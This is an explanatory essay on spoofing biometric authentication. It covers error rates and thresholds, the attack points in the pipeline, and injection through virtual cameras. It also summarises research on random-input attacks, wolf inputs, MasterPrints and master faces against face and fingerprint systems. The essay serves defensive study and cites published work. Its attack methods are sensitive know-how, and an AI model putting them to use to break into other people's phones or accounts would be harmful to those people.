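# Biometric authentication as a target for spoofing, and how its security requirements differ from those of classification

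## How biometric authentication works and where it can be deceived

Biometric authentication automatically checks a claimed identity against a trait of the body or behaviour, such as a face, fingerprint, iris or voice. When someone claims to own a phone or an account, a sensor records the trait, and software compares the recording with one that the owner supplied earlier. If the two are similar enough, the person gets in. Biometric authentication competes with passwords and with physical tokens such as cards, and convenience explains much of its spread. People unlock their phones about 50 times a day, according to measurements cited in *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg, 2020), and few would type a long password that often.

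Biometric authentication gives some people a reason to impersonate others. Spoofing means getting accepted as another person by supplying a false biometric. Following the steps of a genuine login helps show where a false biometric can enter.

### One login from start to finish

Suppose Anna sets up face unlocking on a new phone, a step called enrolment. The camera takes pictures of her face, and a feature extractor, nowadays usually a neural network, turns them into a list of numbers, which the phone stores as her template. According to Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, a good extractor gives very different numbers for different people and very similar numbers for two pictures of the same person. For fingerprints, the features may be simpler, such as the positions of minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or forks.

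The next morning Anna picks up the phone. The camera captures a new image, called the sample, and the extractor converts it to numbers as before. The comparator then scores how similar the new numbers are to the template. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the comparator accepts the sample and the phone unlocks. Other biometrics go through the same steps. *Biometrics 101*, an IBM research report (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2002), divides any biometric system into acquisition, feature extraction, matching and the application behind it, with enrolment and template storage alongside.

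The system has to check whether two samples are similar enough, because Anna's face never produces the same image twice as the light, the angle and her expression change. NIST's *Measuring Strength of Authentication* (2015), a discussion draft from the American standards institute, notes that a system therefore cannot compare hashed biometrics (scrambled by a one-way function) as it compares hashed passwords, since the slightest difference in the input would spoil the match. Somebody has to decide how similar two samples must be for the system to accept them.

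### The threshold and its two errors

Two numbers describe how often the comparator gets this wrong. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with their own template that it wrongly rejects. For a threshold *t*:

- FMR(*t*) = impostor comparisons scoring *t* or more ÷ all impostor comparisons
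- FNMR(*t*) = genuine comparisons scoring below *t* ÷ all genuine comparisons

In an invented example, Anna tries to unlock her own phone ten times and scores 58, 66, 71, 74, 79, 83, 86, 88, 91 and 95 on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten strangers each try once and score 12, 18, 23, 27, 31, 36, 42, 49, 61 and 68.

| Threshold | Strangers accepted | FMR | Anna's attempts rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
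| 50 | 2 (61, 68) | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 65 | 1 (68) | 10% | 1 (58) | 10% |
| 70 | 0 | 0% | 2 (58, 66) | 20% |
| 85 | 0 | 0% | 6 (58 to 83) | 60% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 keeps out the two strangers who passed at 50, but it also rejects Anna in two attempts out of ten. Raising it to 85 rejects her more than half the time and keeps out no more strangers in this example. As long as the two sets of scores overlap, no threshold can eliminate both false acceptances and false rejections. Only a better extractor, a better comparator or better pictures can separate the scores.

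The zeros in the table may be misleading, because a comparator with a true FMR of 20% would still produce no false match among ten strangers about one time in ten. This is why NIST asks for large samples before anyone claims a low error rate. NIST also insists that testers report the two rates together, because a comparator that rejects everybody has an FMR of zero.

The right threshold depends on the application, since raising it improves security but makes the system less convenient. The choice can also change which product is better. Bolle and colleagues describe two comparators whose error curves cross, so one does better when false matches must be rare and the other does better when false rejections must be rare.

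Both rates are also averages over people whose individual rates vary. Bolle and colleagues describe a classification from speaker recognition in which "sheep" are ordinary users the system recognises well, "goats" are users it often rejects, "lambs" are users who are easy to imitate, and "wolves" are people who are good at imitating others. An attacker who can choose a lamb as the victim is much more likely to be accepted than the average rate would indicate.

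A more basic limit is that the FMR, also called the false accept rate, measures only how well a system resists zero-effort impostors, who claim another person's identity but present their own biometric and don't try to imitate that person (Adler, 2007). The ten strangers in the example were impostors of this kind because they just looked into the camera. Mayrhofer and colleagues consider keeping out accidental logins the minimum an authentication system should do, and they count any targeted attack as more powerful. If a stranger had held up a photograph of Anna, the score would belong in neither of the two lists.

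### Authentication, identification and identity proofing

The same comparator can serve different purposes. Unlocking a phone is authentication, a one-to-one comparison in which the system already knows whose template to use. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the current American federal guidance, describes the result of a successful authentication as reasonable assurance that today's user is the same person who used the service before. Anna's phone can therefore recognise her without holding any evidence of her legal name.

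A camera that searches a crowd for people on a watch list does identification. Nobody claims an identity, so the system makes a one-to-many comparison of each passing face with every template on the list. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with the length of the list. If a single comparison has an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and the list holds 10,000 people, a passer-by who is not on it has nearly a 10% chance of setting off an alarm (treating the comparisons as independent). A false match on a phone lets an intruder in, whereas one at a watch-list camera stops an innocent person. A false non-match at the camera lets a wanted person walk past.

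Opening a bank account from home involves identity proofing, which establishes who someone is at the start of the relationship. The applicant typically photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. This is again a one-to-one comparison, but the bank has no template from an earlier visit, so it relies on the document and must check both that the document is genuine and that the face matches it.

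Mistakes made at enrolment persist. Roberts (2006), in *Biometric Attack Vectors and Defences*, uses the term false enrolment for cases where a person enrols with their real face or finger under a false identity, which the system then correctly confirms at each login. Bolle and colleagues conclude that enrolment needs more security than authentication does, preferably with competent supervision. A bank that enrols customers through their own phones gives up that supervision.

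### The points at which an attacker can act

An attacker can interfere with each component of Anna's login and with the links between them. *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001) outlined the security holes of a biometric authentication scheme. The map of eight points that goes back to their work has stayed in use. Roberts reproduces it, and Mayrhofer and colleagues based their own diagram on it in 2020.

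| Point | Place in the pipeline | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | **Sensor** | **Presents a false biometric** |
| **2** | **Link from sensor to feature extractor** | **Feeds in a recorded or fabricated sample** |
| 3 | Feature extractor | Makes it output features of the attacker's choosing |
| 4 | Link from feature extractor to comparator | Replaces the extracted features |
| 5 | Comparator | Makes it output a high score |
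| 6 | Template store | Alters or replaces a template |
| 7 | Link from template store to comparator | Alters the template on its way |
| 8 | Link from comparator to application | Overrides the decision |

Bolle and colleagues extended the list to eleven points in 2002 by including the enrolment process, its link to the template store, and the application itself. Roberts mentions a framework with twenty, and complains that such diagrams become less useful to practitioners as they grow.

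Spoofing happens at points 1 and 2, which Bolle and colleagues considered the greatest threat to biometric systems. Roberts wrote that fake biometrics get the publicity, but attacks that need access to the processing systems perhaps carry the more significant risk. I think both can be right, because they weigh different things. Someone who can rewrite the template store can admit anyone, but has to break into the store first, and the defences against that are much the same as for any other database. In slides on comparing authentication methods, NIST noted that core security controls such as encryption and mutual authentication can mitigate many of the attacks on the map. It singled out matching performance and attacks at the sensor as specific to biometrics.

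Encryption and digital signatures do little to prevent deception at the sensor because, as Roberts himself points out, they protect data once the system has them, and a false finger deceives the sensor before that. He adds that this attack takes little or no technical knowledge of the system. It also has no close parallel in attacks on passwords and tokens. According to *Enhanced Secure Algorithm for Fingerprint Recognition* (2014), replay attacks on fingerprint systems resemble those on other kinds of authentication, but the fake finger is unique to fingerprint systems.

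Point 2 may be an ordinary computer security problem inside a guarded terminal, but it is harder to protect when the customer owns the sensor. NIST warned that when nobody supervises the capture, a malicious user can modify or override the capture device itself. A bank that receives a selfie over the internet has to trust a camera that an attacker may control.

### Kinds of attack

The two forms of spoofing are named after these two points. A presentation attack takes place in front of the sensor, for example with a photograph, a mask, a cast fingerprint or a recording played into a microphone. An injection attack bypasses the sensor and feeds false data into the system behind it. ID Tech Wire's *New Standard Introduced for Assessing Biometric Injection Attacks* describes a common method, the use of virtual cameras, which are programs that imitate a physical camera. The same video of Anna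 is a presentation attack if it is shown to the phone's camera on a screen, and an injection attack if it is inserted into the data stream.

Standards bodies also treat presentation and injection attacks separately. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) covers only attacks on a sensor that is working properly, and excludes tampering with the sensor or its connections. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), a European technical specification, covers injection attacks and leaves presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC series. A product that passed a test under one may therefore never have been tested against the attacks in the other.

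Some attacks involve no false biometric. A robber can force Anna to look at her phone, and an operator with special privileges can overrule a rejection. Bolle and colleagues list both coercion and collusion as threats, but these are not spoofing, because the face in front of the camera may be genuine.

ISO/IEC distinguishes the impostor, who intends to pass as another individual and so needs a false match, from the concealer, who intends not to be recognised as anyone the system knows and so needs a false non-match. Concealment is easier, since any sufficient change of appearance will do. Bolle and colleagues note that makeup or a mask can easily hide a face from a surveillance system, while an impostor has to hide their own features and also reproduce those of one particular person. Concealment makes sense against a watch-list camera but achieves nothing against a phone, which stays locked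 when it does not recognise a face. The ISO/IEC definition of a presentation attack therefore includes both aims, but only the impostor matters for authentication.

Finally, false samples can succeed for different reasons. A photograph of Anna scores highly because it looks like her, and the comparator correctly finds the resemblance. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to exploit a model's errors. It may score highly even if it looks nothing like Anna to a human observer. Jain and colleagues therefore ask separately whether biometric systems have solved spoofing and whether they withstand adversarial perturbations.

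Bolle and colleagues described something close to an adversarial example in 2002, before that term was in use. An attacker might submit an artificial fingerprint with hundreds of minutiae, far more than a finger has, hoping that enough of them would match the template. A comparator that takes the total number of minutiae into account would reject this print, but that check does not help against an accurate cast of the right finger.

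Detecting copies requires a different check. Slides by CITeR (2025), an American research centre for identification technology, distinguish between checking whether a sample matches the stored reference and checking whether it comes from a live person. The comparator performs the first check. Presentation attack detection (PAD), a separate component with its own error rates, performs the second. The categories of attack can overlap, since an attacker may alter a picture of Anna to exploit the comparator's errors and then hold it up to the camera or inject it behind the camera.

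## How authentication differs from classification

Suppose a thief holds a printed photograph of Anna up to her phone. A classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into categories, would be right to label the picture "Anna", because Anna is the person in it. Software that files holiday pictures by the faces in them should recognise her even on a poster. But the phone should stay locked, because the person holding the photograph is not Anna, even though the image and the similarity score may be the same in both cases.

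The filing software only has to determine whom the input resembles, whereas the phone has to determine whether Anna is in front of it now and wants to unlock it. Resemblance is merely evidence of this. It is good evidence among honest users, since few people look that much alike, but very weak evidence against an attacker who presents a copy of Anna's face. A more accurate comparator would not help against such an attacker, and one that handles poor light and odd angles better might even be more likely to accept a glossy print despite the glare.

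### Who supplies the inputs

A classifier's test results predict its later performance only if the later inputs are like the test inputs. Machine-learning researchers usually assume that all examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they come from the same source and that no example affects which one comes next. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, pointed out that an attacker breaks both parts of this assumption. The attacker can look for unusual inputs that the designers never tested. After finding one that works, the attacker can send it again on every later visit.

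The error rates of biometric systems rest on the same assumption, so they cover only zero-effort impostors. *Better Biometrics in Android P* (Mohan, 2018), a post by a Google security engineer, described these rates as metrics borrowed from machine learning. To account for attackers, Google had added two rates in Android 8.1, one for copies such as photographs and recordings, and one for people who try to look or sound like the owner. *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (Inuma, Otsuka and Imai, 2009) called the zero-effort impostor an irrational assumption, because anyone who wants to pass as another person will present that person's biometric or an imitation of it.

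Attackers also choose inputs for other models, such as spam and malware filters. An impostor has to pass as one particular person, which is harder than causing any error at all, but can act after the defender has. Goodfellow considers it fairly easy to train a model against existing attacks, but extremely difficult to build one that holds up when attackers can study it and respond. Authentication systems in use face this harder problem.

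Designers also lack examples of most of what an authentication system must reject. Software that sorts one family's photos by person can learn from pictures of every member. A phone that unlocks for Anna must reject everyone else, as well as every picture, mask and recording. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) describes the common practice of using other enrolled users as the examples to reject. Testers often take their mock attackers from the same group, which makes the measured error rates lower than they would be with strangers.

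Rejecting unfamiliar people may be easier than rejecting inputs that no person would produce. *Relative Attention-based One-Class Adversarial Autoencoder for Continuous Authentication of Smartphone Users* (2022) reports a test in which people from two other datasets acted as impostors against 100 phone users. The system accepted only 0.01% of their attempts. But these impostors behaved as they normally would, so the test provides evidence about how the system handles new people and little about how it handles artificial inputs.

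### What each error costs

Accuracy, the simplest measure of a classifier, counts every mistake equally, but in authentication false rejections and false acceptances have very different consequences. Patrick Grother of NIST observed that a false rejection in a one-to-one comparison may be only an inconvenience, which a second attempt usually remedies. In slides for HDIAC (2020), an information centre of the American defence department, he applied the same contrast to passport gates, where a false acceptance is a matter of border security. A false acceptance is also harder to reverse, because by the time the victim notices it, an impostor may have read her messages or emptied her account.

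Authentication is unusual in that somebody is deliberately trying to cause the more harmful error, which is usually accepting an impostor. Rejecting a legitimate user can also do harm, such as shutting someone out of their own bank account if the bank offers no other way in. Errors are unequally harmful in other fields too, since a medical test that misses a tumour usually does more harm than one that raises a false alarm.

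### The two requirements as formulas

Let *x* be an input, *y* its correct label and *f*(*x*) the system's answer. A good classifier has a low expected loss:

- Risk(*f*) = E[loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)], where the pairs (*x*, *y*) follow a fixed distribution *D*

Here E stands for the average, *D* describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, and the loss measures how bad a wrong answer is. Testers can estimate the risk by drawing a sample from *D* and averaging the losses.

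For authentication, let *S* be the set of all inputs that an attacker can produce, and *q* the number of tries before the system locks. For a user *u*:

- Breach(*f*, *u*, *q*) = the maximum, over all ways of choosing *q* inputs from *S*, of Pr[*f* accepts at least one of them as *u*]

The attacker may pick each input after seeing how the system responded to the previous one. A secure system keeps Breach below some small number for every user while keeping the false non-match rate (FNMR) low.

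The first formula has an average where the second has a maximum, and the two values can differ greatly. A comparator that accepts exactly one of 10,000 strangers' faces as Anna's has an FMR of 0.01% on these strangers, which looks excellent. But if an attacker can find out which face it accepts and reproduce it, Breach is 100% with a single try.

In *Wolf Attack Probability*, Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007) built a security measure on this difference by replacing the false accept rate's average over human samples with the maximum over all possible inputs, including artificial ones. They extended the word "wolf" from people to any input that matches several users' templates. (The master faces in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) are wolves that look like real people.) For one fingerprint comparator, they calculated the chance that a forged print with randomly chosen features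 would agree with a template of 40 minutiae in at least 25 of them. With 40 minutiae in the forgery, the chance was about 2⁻¹¹¹, or practically zero. With 400, one at every possible position, it rose to about 2⁻²¹, or one in two million, for the same comparator and threshold.

Designers can build a limit on the maximum success rate into the comparator. Inuma and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each input, stricter for inputs close to many people's templates. They proved that such a comparator keeps every wolf's success rate below any limit the designer chooses, provided the designer knows exactly how the distances from each possible input to the population's templates are distributed. They conceded that these distributions may be difficult to calculate in practice, and suggested that better estimates would at least lower the success rate.

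Both papers assume an attacker who has no sample of the victim's biometric. Breach also covers an attacker who has one, as long as *S* contains the photograph of Anna. If the photograph yields the same numbers as her face, the comparator accepts it as often as it accepts her, with probability 1 − FNMR. Any threshold that lowers this probability also rejects Anna more often. A comparator alone therefore cannot meet the requirement against good copies, and the rest of the system has to detect them or prevent the attacker from submitting them.

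### The acceptance region

A comparator may also accept inputs that resemble nobody. Zhao and colleagues studied these inputs using the acceptance region, the set of all inputs the system would accept for a given user, whether or not any person could produce them. They scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1. With *n* features, the possible inputs then fill an *n*-dimensional cube of volume 1, so the volume of the acceptance region equals the probability that the system accepts a random input.

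The simplest example is a classifier with one feature, whose value lies between 0 and 1. All of the user's samples fall below 0.5 and everyone else's fall above it, so a boundary at 0.5 makes both error rates zero. But a value drawn at random from that range falls below 0.5 half the time, so an attacker who knows nothing about the user can expect to get in after two random attempts.

In this example the user's samples may cover half the range, so a random number could easily look like a real sample. Real systems have many features, which makes this much less likely. If a user's samples cover at most half the range of each of n features, they occupy at most 2⁻ⁿ of the cube. For the face data in the study, Zhao and colleagues estimated the average share at about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸. Nearly all of the cube is empty, so a random input will practically never land among the user's samples or anyone else's.

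Training does not determine which side of the boundary an empty region falls on, because a learning algorithm only adjusts the boundary until it separates the examples it has. In a variation of the one-feature example, suppose Anna's samples lie between 0.1 and 0.2 and everyone else's between 0.8 and 0.9. A boundary at 0.3 and a boundary at 0.7 both produce error rates of zero, so no test on human samples can distinguish the two systems, but the first accepts 30% of random inputs and the second 70%.

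### Random inputs against sixteen systems

Zhao and colleagues then measured the size of the acceptance region in systems trained on real data. They rebuilt authentication for four biometrics: gait (30 users), touchscreen swipes (35 users), faces (100 people) and voices (118 people). The number of features ranged from 27 for swipes to 1,024 for voices. They tried four learning methods on each biometric: linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate groups of points with a straight boundary; radial SVMs, which use a curved one; random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees; and deep neural networks. In each of the 16 resulting configurations, they trained a separate classifier for each user on equal amounts of data from that user and from others.

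The imagined attacker can send data directly to the classifier, knows how many features it expects and in what range, and learns only whether it accepts each input. The researchers sent a million random feature vectors to each classifier and compared the share it accepted with its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) are the same.

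In 9 of the 16 configurations, the average share of random vectors accepted was higher than the equal error rate. The random forests for faces did worst, with an equal error rate of 3% but 78% of random vectors accepted, so an attacker would need fewer than two attempts on average. Some users were much more exposed than the average. The random forests for voices accepted only 1% of random vectors overall, but one user's classifier accepted nearly all of them.

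Raising the threshold hardly changed the share of accepted vectors for both kinds of SVM and some of the neural networks. The share fell substantially only for the random forests.

The researchers also tested an attacker who can submit only raw inputs, from which the system extracts the features. They generated 100,000 images of random coloured pixels and 100,000 random swipes. The linear SVM for faces had an equal error rate of 5% and accepted 12% of the noise images. The radial SVM accepted 9%, although it had accepted only 1% of random feature vectors. FaceNet, the neural network that extracted the facial features, turned all the noise images into very similar vectors in a tiny part of the cube, where the classifiers had no training examples.

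To find out what makes an acceptance region large, Zhao and colleagues created artificial users whose variability they could control. When they made one user's samples more varied, that user's acceptance region grew until it filled almost the whole cube, while the error rates rose only slightly. More variation among the other users shrank the region, because the classifier drew a tighter boundary. Adding users helped much less, and going from 25 to 150 shrank the region only a little.

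To address this, the researchers added artificial impostors to the training data, since designers cannot make real people more varied. For each user, they generated as many noise vectors as there were genuine samples, with values that tended to fall away from the user's averages, and labelled them all as impostors. For each configuration, the table gives the equal error rate before the change and the percentage of random vectors accepted before and after it.

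| Biometric | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 16 / 24 / 4 | 14 / 18 / 4 | 9 / 3 / 0 | 21.5 / 20 / 0 |
| Swipes | 32.5 / 49 / 1 | 26.5 / 41 / 3 | 21 / 23 / 0 | 32.5 / 30 / 0 |
| Faces | 5 / 15 / 11 | 4 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 78 / 0 | 9.5 / 10 / 4 |
| Voices | 3 / 8 / 6 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 1 / 0 | 11.5 / 8 / 2 |

After the change, 14 of the 16 configurations accepted at most 4% of random vectors, and the face system that had accepted 78% accepted practically none. In 13 of the 16, the error rate on human samples stayed the same or fell. In Zhao and colleagues' figures, random vectors now succeeded less often than human impostors in every configuration except the linear SVMs for faces and voices, although they write that this was true of all 16.

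Adding noise vectors to the training data did not solve the problem with raw inputs. The linear SVM for faces accepted 14% of noise images afterward, slightly more than before. The researchers also had to add features extracted from random images and swipes, which brought acceptance down to 3% or less in all eight configurations they tested.

### How far the result carries

Later studies, including *iCTGAN* (Mo and Kumar, 2022), repeated the attack on new data. *iCTGAN* used three gait datasets, one of them from the original study, and the same four learning methods. On the three datasets, ordinary systems accepted on average 12%, 4.75% and 7.75% of random vectors. Adding the noise lowered these figures to 1%, 0.25% and 3.75%. Artificial impostors from a generative network, a model that learns to produce data like its training data, lowered them a little further.

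*GANTouch* (Agrawal, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) used swipes from 117 people. It found that random vectors raised the false accept rate by an average of 21.5% for ordinary systems and 12.5% for systems trained with a generative network. Vectors computed from other people's swipes raised it more, by 27.5% and 14%. Random inputs are about the least informed attack possible, so the share of them that a system accepts is only a lower bound on Breach. The two later studies share an author, and neither includes faces, for which Zhao and colleagues found the 78%.

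That figure comes from classifiers that Zhao and colleagues trained separately for each user, so it should not be applied to Anna's phone, whose comparator measures how close a sample is to a template. If the comparator accepts only samples within a set distance of the template, its acceptance region stays small in a space with many dimensions. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with one distance-based comparator. It accepted almost no random vectors, but it made more errors on the users' own samples than the learned classifiers did.

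A distance-based comparator can still be vulnerable. Une and colleagues examined one for finger-vein patterns. It labelled each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous, and counted a mismatch only where one image had vein and the other had background. An image made up only of ambiguous pixels therefore had no mismatches with any template, so the comparator accepted it for every user at every threshold. A random search would almost certainly never produce this image, but someone who reads the matching rule can find it in a minute. Une and colleagues found such an input only for the comparator, not for the complete system with its feature extraction.

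The attacker in these experiments also needs access behind the sensor, because nobody can present a random feature vector to a camera. Zhao and colleagues say that their attack applies only after someone has bypassed the front end, including any check for a live person. On the attack map, the attack is a form of injection or feature replacement. They consider such access realistic when a cloud service has a badly configured interface or when an attacker has tampered with the phone's hardware. They built all the systems they tested and did not attack a commercial product.

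### Whether a different loss function would be enough

Zhao and colleagues themselves call authentication a binary classification problem, and one could object that binary classification can account for all the differences. The designers would label the photograph "not Anna", penalize false acceptance heavily, collect examples of spoofing and train the classifier as usual.

Researchers in speaker verification, which authenticates people by their voices, have worked out this view in detail. NIST has used a detection cost function in its speaker evaluations since 1996. According to *t-DCF* (2018), the costs in it can stand for lost money, damage to reputation or annoyed users, but the original function does not readily fit spoofing. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, extended it to systems that have to reject spoofs as well as strangers. As the formula in *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust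 Speaker Verification* (2024) shows, spoofs become a third class with a cost and a frequency of their own. The expected cost of an attempt is the sum of three terms:

- cost of rejecting the user × share of genuine attempts × FNMR
- cost of admitting a stranger × share of zero-effort attempts × FMR
- cost of admitting a spoof × share of spoofing attempts × share of spoofs accepted

Much of the objection is right. Authentication does end in one of two answers, and a cost function can express how much worse one mistake is than the other. Classifier training can also remove real weaknesses, as it did with the noise vectors. *Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) used concepts from research on attacks against machine learning to review biometric security and categorise both known and new vulnerabilities.

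Expected loss is difficult to calculate for a biometric system because it depends on the share of attempts that are spoofs. Suppose a system rejects 2% of genuine attempts, admits 0.1% of strangers and admits 30% of spoofs. Strangers make 1% of the attempts, and a wrongful rejection counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful admission as a loss of 100. If one attempt in 10,000 is a spoof, the expected loss is about 0.02 per attempt, mostly from rejecting genuine users. If one in 100 is a spoof, it is about 0.32, nearly all from spoofing. Attackers determine the share of spoofs, and their decision depends on the system. Goodfellow notes that more vulnerable models may attract more attacks, so a low share of spoofs today may only mean that nobody has yet discovered how well they work.

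Higher penalties for mistakes do not help with inputs that are missing from the distribution either. The expected loss multiplies the penalty for each mistake by how often it occurs in *D*, so even a penalty of a million adds nothing for an input that never occurs there. The random vectors were missing from *D* until Zhao and colleagues added them to the training data. Adding them did not protect against noise images, which the researchers had to think of separately.

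A defender of the objection can require a low expected loss under every distribution over *S*, including one that consists only of the attacker's best inputs. This is mathematically sound, and it turns the expected loss into the maximum in the formula for Breach. Authentication is then still a form of classification, but the guarantee now covers every distribution over *S*, so testers can no longer verify it by drawing a sample from one of them.

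Replayed data remains a problem under any loss function. Suppose an attacker records the data a camera sends during one of Anna's logins and later sends the same data to the system, bypassing the camera. The classifier receives the same *x* both times but should accept the first and reject the second. No function of *x* alone can do this, so the system needs further evidence, such as when the data was recorded and by which camera.

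## What a false match rate says about guessing

An attacker who has no photograph or recording of Anna has to guess, and the false match rate (FMR) seems to measure how hard that is. A random guess at a four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and a comparator with an FMR of 1 in 10,000 accepts a random stranger's face equally often. By that measure, finding a face that unlocks Anna's phone should be as hard as guessing her PIN.

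Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, describe the zero-effort impostor, whose success rate is the false match rate, as the usual security baseline for face recognition. They explain that most stronger attacks become infeasible when the attacker has only a few tries, learns only whether each one succeeded, and doesn't know how the system works internally.

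### The arithmetic

If every try has the same chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of getting in at least once in *q* tries is:

- 1 − (1 − FMR)^*q*

At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one false match is about 0.05% for 5 tries, 0.1% for 10, 0.5% for 50 and 1% for 100. A thief guessing random four-digit PINs has almost the same chances. The chances differ noticeably only over thousands of tries, because a thief who never repeats a PIN is certain to find the right one by the ten-thousandth try, while 10,000 random faces have only about a 63% chance of producing a match.

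Systems usually allow only a few failures in a row, but Paik and Hwang note that the limit may reset periodically or after a successful login. An attacker who gets five tries a day can make 100 in 20 days.

An attacker who doesn't care whose account it is can do much better. Five tries against each of 100,000 accounts should open about 50 of them (100,000 × 0.05%), and limiting the tries per account doesn't prevent this. The same attack on randomly assigned PINs would also open about 50, so the biometric is still comparable to a PIN, but that is less reassuring here than for a single phone.

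The formula holds only if each try uses a different face. An intruder who shows their own face five times has made little more than one guess, because pictures of the same face will get similar scores. A thief with a stolen phone therefore runs out of guesses quickly, unless they have pictures of other people and the phone accepts pictures. Someone who can send images to a bank over the internet may have thousands of faces to try.

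The FMR also depends on the people in the test. Paik and Hwang set the thresholds of five face recognition systems to give an FMR of 0.1% on one large collection of photographs, then tested the systems on three others. On two of these, the FMR was between 0.09% and 0.23%. On the third, a small collection called AgeDB-30, it was between 0.37% and 0.83%, or roughly four to eight times the original rate. A bank whose customers differ from the people in the vendor's test may therefore have a different FMR from the one the vendor advertises.

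### The worst case

The PIN comparison is flawed mainly because the FMR is an average. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers and a comparator with an FMR of 1 in 10,000. A stranger's face matches ten customers on average, but one face may match 1,000 customers and many others none. An attacker who finds that face and tries it on a random account has a 1% chance of success, a hundred times the FMR. PINs have the same weakness when people choose their own, since a thief will try 1234 first if it is popular.

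Une and colleagues define the wolf attack probability (WAP) as the largest share of users' templates that any single input matches. The WAP is a worst-case maximum and the FMR is an average, so the WAP can never be lower. For a randomly assigned four-digit PIN, the average and maximum are both 1 in 10,000, so the PIN comparison is fair only if the comparator's WAP is also close to its FMR.

Une and colleagues also proved that an attacker needs at least 1/WAP inputs to cover every user. Each input covers at most a fraction WAP of the templates, so *l* inputs cover at most *l* × WAP of them. If the face in the bank example is the strongest possible input, the WAP is 1%. An attacker then needs at least 100 inputs to cover all the customers, and five tries on one account have at most a 5% chance of succeeding.

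This limit holds for any attacker who has no sample of the victim's biometric, however clever they are. It depends heavily on the threshold. Une and colleagues calculated that the WAP of the fingerprint comparator described earlier rises from about one in two million to about 57% if only 10 minutiae have to match instead of 25.

They could calculate these values because the comparator followed a simple rule. For a neural network, nobody can check every possible input, so researchers search for strong wolves. The WAP is at least as high as the match rate of any wolf they find, but it could still be high if the search fails.

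### MasterPrints

*DeepMasterPrints* (2017) explains that the small fingerprint sensor in a phone captures only part of a finger, and that the system compares this partial print with all the partial prints the user has enrolled. Every enrolled print gives the attacker another chance. If a user has ten and the false match rate of a single comparison is 1 in 10,000, a random print gets in about once in 1,000 tries, the same odds as guessing a three-digit PIN. Measuring a fingerprint system against a PIN therefore requires the false match rate for a complete attempt, which covers all the enrolled prints.

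Partial prints also contain less detail than full ones, so prints from different people are more likely to match. Roy, Memon and Ross coined the term MasterPrint for a partial print that matches many people. According to *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019), they counted a print as a MasterPrint if it matched at least 4% of the other subjects. In an experiment with 8,220 enrolled partial prints, they found 1,203 MasterPrints. Any of these would be at least 400 times as likely to succeed in one try as a random guess at a four-digit PIN.

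Roy and colleagues also made artificial MasterPrints, but only as lists of minutiae. *DeepMasterPrints* notes that images reconstructed from such lists look so synthetic that a system could probably detect them, and that comparators that also use other information, such as ridge spacing, may not be vulnerable. It therefore used a neural network to generate images of whole partial prints. Because no single print is likely to open every account, *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) looked for sets of prints that together match as many users as possible.

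### The dispute over master faces

Face recognition normally uses the whole face, so it was less obvious that the same attack would work. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2020) claimed that it did. The team used a neural network that generates realistic faces to search for a master face, one that matches as many people as possible. The search took less than 24 hours on an ordinary PC. The faces it produced matched between 6% and 35% of people, depending on the system and the photographs, though they failed on some systems. The thresholds were very lenient. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) put the FMR at these thresholds between 1% and 3%, at least 100 times the rate in the PIN comparison.

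Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf used stricter thresholds in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021). For two of their three face recognition models the FMR was about 1 in 1,000, and for the third they used the threshold its developer recommended. A single master face matched between 17% and 22% of people whose photographs were not used to make it. Nine master faces together matched between 44% and 64% of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used collection of photographs. Nine random faces at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 would match about 0.9% of people. Shmelkin and colleagues concluded that face authentication is "extremely vulnerable".

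Their results also suggest where the unevenness comes from. Many of the master faces looked old, and the researchers noted that white men over 60 vary less in LFW than younger white men do, so one face can match a larger part of the group. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* proposed more generally that master faces come from dense areas of the template space, where the templates of many people lie close together. In the paper's simulated presentation attacks, the faces could generally still match other people.

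Terhörst and colleagues doubted that these results applied to modern systems. The models under attack were old, the test collections were small, and the attackers had usually tested each face on the model they had made it for. Terhörst and colleagues tested both groups' published images on six recent models, using more than 50,000 photographs from three collections. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, a master face matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people, even though matching any one of a person's photographs counted. The scores resembled those of zero-effort impostors. The faces did no better on LFW, although both groups had used much of it to make them.

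They also argued from geometry that the attack should weaken as face recognition improves. They imagined a template space in which no two people match and calculated how many people a single master face could match. The number of people who fit in such a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the number that one face can match grows much more slowly, so with 128 or more dimensions a master face would match a negligible share of people. They calculated this exactly only for 3 to 10 dimensions and extrapolated from there.

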